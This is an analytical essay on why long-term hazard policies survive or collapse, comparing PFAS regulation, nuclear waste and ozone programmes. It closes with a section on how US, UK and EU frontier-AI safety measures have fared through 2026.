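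Since 2007, European law has made companies more responsible for providing data on the hazards of their chemicals, under the principle of "no data, no market". For PFAS, the European Court of Auditors found that this principle has remained largely theoretical, because companies' submissions contain too little information to judge the hazards of most of these chemicals. Companies have to provide little or no information about chemicals made in small quantities, and they do not have to register polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics. A third of EU countries carried out no checks aimed at PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

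Governments can also fail to collect their own evidence. Two former EPA officials say the Trump administration stalled a study of which industries discharge PFAS in their wastewater (PBS News, *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater*, 2026).

### One PFAS after another

3M replaced PFOS with shorter molecules of the same family, and DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX. The companies argued that the new chemicals leave the body faster, which is largely true. But the replacements last just as long in the environment, and some are harder to filter out of water. By 2017, residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, had learned that GenX was in the river that supplied their tap water. In 2021, the EPA set a lower safe daily dose for GenX than it had set for PFOA in 2016.

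The European Court of Auditors reports that restricting one PFAS often leads to its replacement with another. Replacing CFCs with HCFCs at least reduced the damage to ozone by a known amount, but manufacturers often had little data on how harmful the new PFAS were.

Restricting one PFAS in the EU takes five years on average. If each replacement had an 80 per cent chance of also being hazardous, a government would need an average of five restrictions (1 ÷ 0.2) before industry arrived at a safe product, which would take 25 years. With a 20 per cent chance, it would need an average of 1.25 restrictions, which would take a little over six years. Neither figure includes the time it takes to discover the harm, which for PFOA was decades.

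The treaty has also dealt with PFAS a few at a time:

| Chemicals | Year of listing |
|---|---|
| PFOS and related compounds | 2009 (restricted, not eliminated) |
| PFOA and related compounds | 2019 |
| PFHxS and related compounds | 2022 |
| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids | 2025 |

Each entry covers many compounds, so progress is faster than four listings in sixteen years would suggest. But GenX is not listed, and PFHxS was itself used to replace PFOS.

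### Lawsuits and 3M's exit

Lawsuits did more than regulation to change the companies' behaviour, at least in the United States, first by producing evidence and then by making the companies pay compensation. To settle a class action in 2004, DuPont agreed to fund an independent health study. About 69,000 people who lived near the Parkersburg plant took part, and no regulator had ordered a study of that size. By 2012 the scientists had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours paid $671 million to settle about 3,500 claims from people with those conditions.

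Minnesota's attorney general sued 3M in 2010 and settled for $850 million in 2018, then published internal 3M documents that other plaintiffs could use. Thousands of claims over firefighting foam followed, many from water suppliers. In December 2022, six months before the first trial was due to start, 3M announced that it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025. In June 2023 it agreed to pay water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over 13 years. DuPont, Chemours and Corteva settled similar claims for $1.18 billion.

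Although Chemours still makes PFAS, 3M could afford to stop, much as DuPont could afford to give up CFCs. 3M estimated its PFAS sales at about $1.3 billion a year, or 4 per cent of its revenue, with about 16 per cent of those sales left as earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The settlement equalled about eight years of those sales, or fifty years of those earnings. The company attributed its decision to tightening regulation and changing expectations among customers and investors, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

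Liability is a weak deterrent when companies pay decades after the decision. If 3M had known in 1978 that it would owe $10.3 billion in 2023, and had discounted later costs at 8 per cent a year, it would have valued the debt at about $320 million. But it could not have known that anyone would trace the chemicals or prove harm. The managers who made the decisions had also retired long before the company paid. The settlements mostly pay for filtering tap water, not for cleaning up rivers and soil.

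### The American limits on drinking water

In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) lists limits of 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 parts per trillion each for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX. A further rule covers mixtures of certain PFAS. DuPont's internal guideline for PFOA in 1991 was 1 part per billion, 250 times the federal limit. Water suppliers had until 2027 to finish testing and until 2029 to comply.

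A year later the new administration announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give suppliers until 2031 to meet them, and that it would drop the rest. This has been harder than announcing it. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires any revised limit to protect health at least as well as the old one, so the agency could not simply choose weaker numbers. It argued instead that its predecessors had skipped a required stage of public comment. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records what followed:

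- In September 2025 the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the disputed limits. The court refused in January 2026.
- In February it asked the court to set aside that part of the case while it repealed the limits itself. The court refused again in March.
- On 18 May it formally proposed the repeal and the two-year extension.
- On 18 September the court heard arguments on the 2024 rule, which water suppliers and chemical companies had challenged.

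Neither proposal was final by 21 November 2026, according to Jones, so all the 2024 limits still applied. Twenty-six Democratic senators had asked the agency in August to drop the repeal (Willson 2026, *Dems ask EPA to reconsider 'forever chemicals' rollback*). Unlike the work at Yucca Mountain, the water limits continue until a formal repeal is complete, which gives opponents time to object. But a supplier that expects a limit to disappear may put off buying filters, so the announcement could cause delay even if the repeal fails.

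Measures without this protection have been easier to remove. In September the EPA withdrew guidelines meant to keep PFAS out of drinking water (Weston, 2026, *EPA withdraws environmental guidelines designed to stop PFAS from entering drinking water*). About 3.5 million people in North Carolina, or one in three, drink contaminated water.

The costs and benefits of the limits are closer than those of phasing out CFCs were. In 2024 the EPA estimated the measurable costs and benefits of the limits at about $1.5 billion a year each, while the benefits of the Montreal Protocol to the United States were about 170 times the costs. The EPA could not assign a dollar value to some of the expected health benefits, and water suppliers argue that their costs will be much higher than the estimate. Delay is part of the reason for the difference, because by 2024 the only alternative to drinking the chemicals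 was paying to filter them out. Keeping PFOA out of the Ohio River in 1984 would have cost far less.

### Europe's attempt to restrict the whole family

The European Commission promised in October 2020 to phase out PFAS except where society cannot do without them. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway announced a proposal in 2021 and submitted it in 2023. It covers nearly every chemical with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom. As first drafted, the ban would start 18 months after adoption, and listed uses would get another 5 or 12 years. Companies would have to show that they needed more time for a particular use, instead of being free to sell a PFAS until an official proved it harmful.

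The scientific review ended on 19 November 2026, when the EU chemicals agency's economic committee adopted its final opinion. The process had formally begun almost five and a half years earlier, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The committee supports a restriction, and legislation is due in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). If the EU adopts the law that year and keeps the longest exemptions in the 2023 draft, some uses will continue until about 2040.

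The European Court of Auditors found that the EU has not begun any other PFAS restriction since it proposed to deal with every PFAS at once. The auditors blame the proposal's wide scope and complexity for its slow progress, but they did not examine the economic effects of a restriction, which are much of what the agency had to study. Some countries have acted alone. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, clothing and ski wax from January 2026, but its parliament left out frying pans after a campaign by the manufacturer of Tefal. *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) cites an estimate that PFAS cost European health systems €52–84 billion a year.

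### One chemical at a time or the whole class

Industry's main objection is that PFAS have too little in common for a single rule. Manufacturers point especially to fluoropolymers such as Teflon, whose molecules are too large to pass easily into living cells and do not dissolve in water. These materials line chemical pipes, seal chipmaking equipment and coat some medical implants. A replacement seal that fails could cause more harm than the PFAS it replaced. This is a good argument for treating the finished plastic differently from PFOA, but it is less convincing as a defence of manufacturing, because DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon and released it into the air and water around Parkersburg.

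In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, published by the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, the business scholar Ans Kolk says that PFAS also have far more uses than CFCs did, that each use needs separate examination, and that the large producers have had little incentive to find substitutes. A substitute such as a wax coating or a silicone might be sold by a different company from the one that makes the fluorine compounds.

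Examining each chemical separately would take even longer. If the EU ran twenty restrictions at once, each covering ten chemicals and taking five years, it would need 35 years to get through the 1,400 PFAS now in use, and companies could introduce more in the meantime.

In *The concept of essential use*, Ian Cousins and colleagues (2019) suggested a compromise based on an idea from the ozone treaty. They keep the whole class together but sort its uses into three groups. Some uses, such as ski wax, are merely convenient and can end at once. Others, such as most firefighting foam, matter but have substitutes. Uses in the third group are necessary and so far have no substitute, so they stay exempt while companies look for alternatives. Regulators then have to decide whether a raincoat needs fluorine, which is usually easier than deciding whether a particular molecule will cause cancer in forty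 years.

This seems the better approach for PFAS, because many replacements have turned out to be hazardous or untested. It works only if exemptions end when substitutes appear, and users of a chemical have a strong incentive to say that none exists. Companies and other organisations sent the EU agency more than 5,600 comments on the 2023 proposal, many asking for exemptions.

In June, Πιτσιλλούδης (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency, in *Η Κομισιόν εξετάζει νέους περιορισμούς για τα «αιώνια χημικά»*, that the European Commission was considering a ban on "forever chemicals" in consumer products and a gradual phase-out in industry where alternatives exist. It makes sense to start with consumer products, because many already have substitutes. But some of the worst contamination has come from factories, which would probably keep their exemptions longest.

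## What ends a deadlock and what keeps a programme alive afterwards

Governments made decisions about both Yucca Mountain and CFCs, but only the limits on CFCs lasted. The pressure that forces a government to decide is evidently not enough to make its successors uphold the decision, so we need separate explanations for why governments decide and why their decisions last.

### A solution has to be ready before the crisis

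The best-known account of how governments come to act is by John Kingdon, an American political scientist, who published it in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon argued that three processes run side by side, largely independently:

- **Problems.** An accident or a worsening statistic persuades officials that a situation needs government action.
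- **Solutions.** Specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years, whether or not any politician wants them.
- **Politics.** Elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do.

A major change becomes possible when all three come together in a "policy window", which is usually brief. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains why this favours people who already have a proposal. Politicians' attention shifts quickly between issues, but a workable plan for a major change takes years or decades to develop. By the time the window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

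The ozone treaty fits this account fairly well. When scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, treaty talks were already under way and DuPont knew of possible replacements for CFCs. If they had reported it ten years earlier, there would have been no talks to speed up.

The theory's weakness is that almost any decision looks afterwards like a meeting of problem, solution and politics. Cairney complains that most scholars apply it superficially. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes more precise later versions. Some separate the window in which an issue gets onto the agenda from the one in which a government adopts a policy. Vetoes and party numbers matter more in the second window. In one version, the first window produces only a commitment to act. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was such a commitment.

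### What disasters change, and for how long

A triggering event can open a policy window, though it often doesn't. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An MIT OpenCourseWare summary of his work gives three reasons why sudden events help groups that want change: people judge existing policy more harshly when they pay attention to it, officials have little time to present the event in a favourable light, and campaigners find it easier to recruit. But Signé notes that the effect depends on conditions before the event, such as public interest in the subject and organised groups ready to use the opportunity. It also helps if the cause of the harm is clear.

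Earthquakes and hurricanes show how much this preparation matters. Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster*, analysed how the *New York Times* covered both between 1990 and 2002:

| | Earthquakes | Hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stories | 345 | 376 |
| Stories written when there was no current event | 61% | 3% |
| Stories about an actual event that discussed preventing damage | 16% | 4% |

Reporters wrote about earthquake risk even when nothing had happened, and an earthquake was four times as likely as a hurricane to prompt discussion of prevention. One likely reason is that seismologists and engineers already had proposals to offer. However, newspaper coverage is only a rough guide to policy.

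Interest in prevention fades quickly even after a severe disaster. The best time to build more safely is during reconstruction, but Birkland finds that residents and officials mostly want to rebuild and then turn to other concerns. In 1988 Congress tried to encourage prevention during reconstruction by allowing grants for it worth up to 10 per cent of federal spending on repairing public facilities after a disaster. From 1988 to mid-1996, the grants came to less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief. Congress raised the limit after the Midwest floods of 1993, but a community still had to suffer a disaster before it could get a grant. A fund for prevention before disasters followed in 2000, but it had too little money to make much difference.

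Long-horizon hazards seldom produce a triggering event. Nothing newsworthy happens to spent fuel in a cask, and PFAS spread through drinking water for decades without any single event that could be called a disaster. The ozone hole was unusual because it was discovered suddenly, although the process that caused it was slow.

Decisions on these hazards have therefore more often followed a deadline, a lawsuit or the loss of an easier alternative. Finland's ban on exporting nuclear waste meant that Eurajoki would be left with waste whether or not it hosted the repository, and the EPA had to decide about CFCs because campaigners had sued it. Political scientists call the campaigners' tactic venue shopping, in which people who are losing an argument in one institution take it to another. The lawyers who sued over PFAS did the same when regulators failed to act.

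A deadline forces a decision only if missing it hurts the people who have to decide. Congress could not let pension cheques bounce in 1977, but the Energy Department lost none of its own budget when it failed to collect spent nuclear fuel in 1998. Countries that miss the 2028 deadline for PCBs will probably lose nothing either.

### How long programmes and agencies survive

In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman understated how often US agencies end, because his sample left out those that Congress or a president had created after 1923 and closed before 1973. The sample therefore consisted largely of survivors. He found that only 27 of its 421 agencies had ended, which seemed to confirm the common belief that government bodies never die.

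Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, corrected this by following 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. That is 59 per cent, although the article gives it as 62. Lewis then estimated how an agency's circumstances changed its risk of ending in any given year:

| Circumstance | Effect on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| The president's party differs from the one in office when the agency began | About 67% higher |
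| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| The country is at war | More than twice as high |
| Congress created the agency by law, instead of the executive creating it | About half |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear effect |

An agency is most at risk when one party controlled the government at the agency's creation and the other party now controls all of it. Such an agency is about 25 per cent less likely to survive thirty years.

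Lewis's figures also show 251 agency endings in about 6,500 agency-years, or nearly 4 per cent a year. Opposing presidents were in office for 46 per cent of that time, so the risk of an agency ending in a four-year term is roughly 11 per cent under a friendly president and 18 per cent under an opposing one. With five terms of each, an agency would have about a one-in-five chance of lasting the forty years that a repository can easily take.

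An agency's work usually lasts longer than the agency, because Congress tends to move an abolished agency's functions elsewhere. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, summarised their results to Grossmann on a Niskanen Center podcast. In each of its first ten years, a programme has about a 1 per cent chance of ending and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of either ending or changing substantially. About 15 per cent of programmes end within twenty years.

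These figures imply that the yearly risk of ending falls to about 0.6 per cent in the second decade. If it stayed there, about three programmes in four would last forty years. But between 34 and 40 per cent would have ended or changed substantially in the first ten years. A count of legal endings also misses programmes that exist only in law. The Yucca Mountain programme, for example, still counts as surviving because Congress has never repealed the law behind it.

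Patashnik also cites a study by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that a law's chance of repeal rises for about a decade after enactment. He treats this as much the same result. But if the risk does rise for that long, a programme that has survived its first four years may be about to face its most dangerous years, perhaps because its opponents need time to win power.

Research on whether the way a law passed affects its survival is harder to interpret. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that only one party supported. But Patashnik and Zelizer report in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found laws are more likely to last in their original form if one party controlled the whole government when they passed. Both findings could be right, because a party in full control can still win votes from its opponents,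 and laws passed under divided government may contain compromises that both sides later want to revise. Votes from both parties don't guarantee survival. Congress overrode Nevada's veto of Yucca Mountain by a wide margin, and the programme still stopped.

The benefit of creating a body by law is clearer. The director of the American federal emergency agency started Project Impact, which gave communities money to prepare for disasters. Seattle, which had taken part, suffered relatively little damage in a 2001 earthquake, and supporters gave the programme some of the credit. The new administration ended it that year anyway, and members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because Congress had not created it. This may also explain some of Lewis's result, although the agencies Congress creates by law probably also had more support to begin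 with.

### Why some reforms come undone

The survival figures show when programmes are at risk, but not how supporters can protect them. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik examined American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, pollution permits and government purchasing, and concluded that the lasting ones had broken up the group of agencies, politicians and businesses that ran the old system.

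*How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) recounts how airline deregulation abolished the board that had set the rules and bankrupted the airlines that had benefited most from them. New airlines entered the market, and companies invested in routes that made sense only without the old controls. By contrast, the purchasing reforms of the 1990s left the old interest groups in place. Although Kelman had helped to lead those reforms, he accepted Patashnik's view that they might not last.

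Government Executive's *The Vulnerability of ‘Reform’* (2010) gives two of his less successful cases:

- The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates for millions of people, but they did not organise to defend it, and businesses gradually won back their exemptions.
- The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 protected older people against very large medical bills. It collected the taxes before the benefits began, and Congress repealed it after 16 months.

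Having an ally in office is not enough either. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that George H. W. Bush was vice president when the tax reform passed, and as president pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

These are case studies, so they provide no estimate of how much each feature matters, and it is easy to find a reason for a failure afterwards. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance reform, is a better test because Patashnik made his forecast before it passed. He expected trouble because the costs would come years before most of the benefits, one party opposed the law and the main interest groups would remain as they were. The law survived, so he was too pessimistic about the law as a whole. But Scheffler (2024) finds that Congress and the courts have repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some of which never took effect. The parts that people could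 already use did better, but the losses included a tax on expensive insurance plans and a board meant to control costs, which economists had considered important for the long run.

That is discouraging for any policy investment. Patashnik and Kent Weaver have argued that a policy is at particular risk if its benefits are spread thinly while some groups suffer large losses soon. This describes most action on long-horizon hazards. The ozone treaty largely avoided the problem because chemical companies built factories for the substitutes and would have lost money if CFCs had returned. Few businesses have a similar interest in a repository until construction starts.

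Stuart Kasdin, who appears in the same podcast, found that social programmes funded through tax breaks or permanent entitlements were more likely to survive. The American nuclear waste programme has neither kind of funding.

### Offices that speak for future generations

Some countries have created an official body to represent people who cannot yet vote. This is only one of many options. Boston collected more than 70 existing or proposed remedies for short-term thinking, which range from better forecasting to constitutional limits on what politicians may decide. Four of the best-known bodies have had quite different histories:

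| Body | Main powers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Could demand information from ministries, comment on bills and ask for time to prepare its comments | Parliament left the post empty from 2006 and abolished it in 2010 |
| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, 2008 | Could investigate complaints, take part in court cases and seek to stop activities that harmed the environment | Became a deputy to a general ombudsman in 2012, with much weaker powers |
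| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, 2016 | Can review public bodies and make recommendations that they have to answer publicly | Still in place |
| The United Kingdom's Climate Change Committee, 2008 | Advises on legally binding five-year emissions limits and reports on progress to Parliament | Still in place, but the Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the law behind it |

Israel's only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. His right to ask for time gave him some power to delay a bill. Members of parliament complained about the office's cost and its interference in their work, and when Shoham's term ended, they stopped it without a vote by not appointing a successor.

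Hungary's commissioner had stronger powers, but they lasted less than four years. The government elected in 2010 wrote a new constitution that merged several ombudsmen into one office, so the change did not single out the one for future generations. The deputy who now has the job can advise and recommend, but mostly has to persuade the chief ombudsman to act.

The Welsh commissioner cannot block anything. The first, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped the project in 2019. It cited the cost as well as the environmental damage, so her influence is uncertain. Labour led every Welsh government during the first ten years of the law that created the post, so the office had not yet faced a change of ruling party.

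The two bodies that could delay other people's decisions lost that power, while the two that mainly advise have survived. Four cases are too few to show that strong powers cause a body's downfall, but politicians plausibly tolerate advice more easily than obstruction.

The Climate Change Committee has probably had more effect than its own powers suggest, because the law that created it also obliges the government to set and meet emissions limits. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans did not satisfy that law. Without such duties, ministers could ignore the committee's advice. The committee also depends on ministers for appointments, and it had an interim chair for about two years after Lord Deben left in 2023.

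### Six conditions compared across seven programmes

The programmes for nuclear waste, ozone-depleting chemicals and persistent pollutants differ in six ways that could explain how well they lasted. In the table, "protected money" means money that does not need a new political decision each year, and "penalty" means that those who stay out or stall lose something. The table leaves out Canada because it chose its nuclear waste site only in 2024.

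| Programme | Ready substitute or method | Protected money | Body outside yearly politics | Consent or compensation | Scheduled review | Penalty | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, spent fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repository licensed |
| Sweden, spent fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under construction |
| United Kingdom, nuclear waste | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Advice only | No | No site |
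| United States, spent fuel | Yes | No | No | Partly | Advice only | No | Halted |
| CFCs | For some uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost eliminated |
| PCBs | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Most countries missed the 2025 deadline |
| PFAS, United States | For some uses | No | No | No | Yes | Only later, in court | Some limits may be repealed |

The penalty for stalling in Finland is money left in the waste fund, and in Sweden it was the ban on fuelling new reactors. The American programme offered Nevada benefits but not a final say.

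Having a method ready does not explain why some programmes succeed and others fail. Finland and the United States both planned to bury spent fuel deep underground, and PCBs had substitutes long before countries missed the deadline for removing them. The availability of a method has more effect on when governments act. They restricted CFCs in spray cans years before they restricted them in refrigerators, as Kingdon's account would predict.

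Scheduled review does not distinguish them either. Members of the Stockholm Convention are supposed to review progress on PCBs every five years, and US law requires the EPA to review drinking-water limits every six. Reviews of the ozone treaty have achieved more because members can act on them through the adjustment procedure, whereas a review that produces only a report postpones the hard decision.

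A nuclear waste site appears to need local consent in most countries. The Finnish and Swedish companies failed to secure sites until they asked communities first. But Britain also lets communities refuse and still has no site. Compensation played a similar role for CFCs by persuading India and China to join the Montreal Protocol.

Protected money, a body outside yearly politics and a penalty for stalling most clearly distinguish the programmes that succeeded. Finland, Sweden and the ozone treaty had all three, while the other programmes had at most partial versions. Each feature changes what happens when politicians do nothing. Finnish companies keep working on nuclear waste and paying for it when their government ignores the issue, whereas the American programme is left without money. Lewis found no clear benefit from a separate budget line, perhaps because Congress still has to fund it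 every year.

The table cannot show which of these features matters most, because it covers only seven programmes and the features nearly always occur together. Anyone scoring the programmes also knows how they turned out, and may be tempted to find more good features in the successful ones.

The programmes' histories give better evidence on some points. Protected funding has the most direct support, because the American programme stopped when it could not get money already in its own fund. But secure funding alone would not have completed Yucca Mountain, because Nevada would still have fought the licence.

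## How government AI safety measures have fared across elections

Governments began to adopt measures on frontier AI in late 2023, and the party in power has since changed in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The measures are mainly presidential orders, public institutes that ministers set up without legislation, and statutes. A president can cancel an order alone, but repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature. If legal form matters as much as it seemed to for nuclear waste and ozone, the statutes should have lasted longest.

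### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed the first major American measure, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

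Congress could have put these duties into law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had a framework for AI legislation, but the Senate had not acted on it by the November 2024 election. Three days later, the newsletter Transformer called the framework "dead" and predicted that Donald Trump would repeal Biden's order. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term.

The practical loss was fairly small. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, describes Biden's main requirements for AI and cloud companies as minor compared with the controls Trump introduced later.

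### Two institutes that kept working under new names

The US AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, was also not established by statute, but it survived. The Biden administration set it up within the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The latest name matches a September 2026 order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

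The testing continued under the new administration. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the institute examine models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The government institute tests models only with developers' consent and cannot stop a release, so opponents of regulation had little reason to close it. It is less clear how much of its work has survived. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask whether changes of leadership and staff have reduced the institute's capacity and independence.

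Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour took office the following July and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security and less on bias. The institute still tests frontier models, but it is part of a government department and has no statutory powers. Labour had also promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

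### Oversight returns in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), the White House prepared an order on early access to such models, then withdrew it after technology executives had arrived for the signing. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. It gave the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in a leaked draft.

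The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following procedure:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
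3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The government helps the developer choose those partners, who use the model early to find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems.

The 30 days therefore run before the release to partners, which may come some time before the public release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. The White House also denied overseeing AI models at all, according to the law firm King & Spalding. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed licensing by order anyway, because it had not invoked any statute that allows licensing.

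Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models for all users. They returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

Export law was an awkward tool for this. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but a Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that a model's future answers don't exist yet, so it is hard to treat access to the model as a release of those answers. The department could in principle have added the models themselves to its list of controlled goods, but the category that would have covered them was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

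OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The think tank calls the result a de facto licensing system, since any company thinking of refusing a request would remember what had happened to Anthropic.

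That description fits the effect on these two companies, but the arrangement lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law normally includes. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, notes that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A later president could drop such a system without repealing anything.

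### Why the administration changed course

Trump's order came sixteen months after Biden's ended. The most likely reason for the change is that one AI hazard had become immediate. A model that can find software flaws at scale threatens banks and power grids while the present government is in office, so the officials who bear the burden of acting also benefit, rather than only their successors. The June order includes promises of help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, where an attack would quickly become a political problem.

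The order's narrow scope supports this explanation. Its tests cover only hacking, whereas Biden's order also dealt with biological risks. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The NSA also has the leading role, while the agency that houses the AI institute is one of several to be consulted. The administration could therefore describe this oversight as national security instead of regulation.

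Some observers suspect that the government acted against Anthropic out of hostility rather than concern for safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says it was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon that someone had got round a model's safeguards. It adds that the government's bad relationship with Anthropic makes it hard to know whether safety was the reason. The Defense Department had been fighting the company over a contract since February. Hostility might explain the harsh treatment of Anthropic, but not the general order of 2 June or the request to OpenAI. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate.

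Parts of the industry disliked the improvised rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. The James Madison Institute objects that any administration that inherits a checkpoint for new models will use it for political ends.

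The change of course was also incomplete. In September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the same event, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

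### State laws and attempts to override them

With no federal statute, the most detailed American AI safety duties come from two states. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

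New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Transformer described the changes in a headline as having gutted the bill. The final version still gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Many in the industry would prefer a single national law that overrides state laws, an approach known as pre-emption. A trade group responded to SB 53 by asking Congress for a unified national framework, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Republicans in Congress had already tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to a compromise and abandoned it within a day. The Senate then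 removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

In December 2025 Trump told officials to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that this order "neutered" the states. That overstates its effect, because a president cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and SB 53 took effect on schedule in January. The threat may still have discouraged other states from passing laws of their own, though that would be hard to measure.

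### The European Union postpones part of its law

The European Union finished its AI Act in May 2024, a few weeks before elections that moved the European Parliament to the right. The new Parliament has kept the law but agreed to delay parts of it. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026 and now start in December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

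The European Commission had a fair argument for the delay, because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. Companies had also lobbied hard for more time. The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI and have applied since August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach these duties. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

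A statute therefore does not guarantee that its duties will start on time, but moving the dates required a public proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member governments.

### Whether statutes outlasted orders

| Measure | Legal form | What reversal would take, or took | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Executive order | A president's signature | Revoked in January 2025 |
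| US AI institute, 2023 | Office within a department | A decision by the administration | Working, renamed twice |
| UK AI institute, 2023 | Office within a department | A decision by ministers | Working, renamed once |
| Order on early access, June 2026 | Executive order | A president's signature | In force, framework secret |
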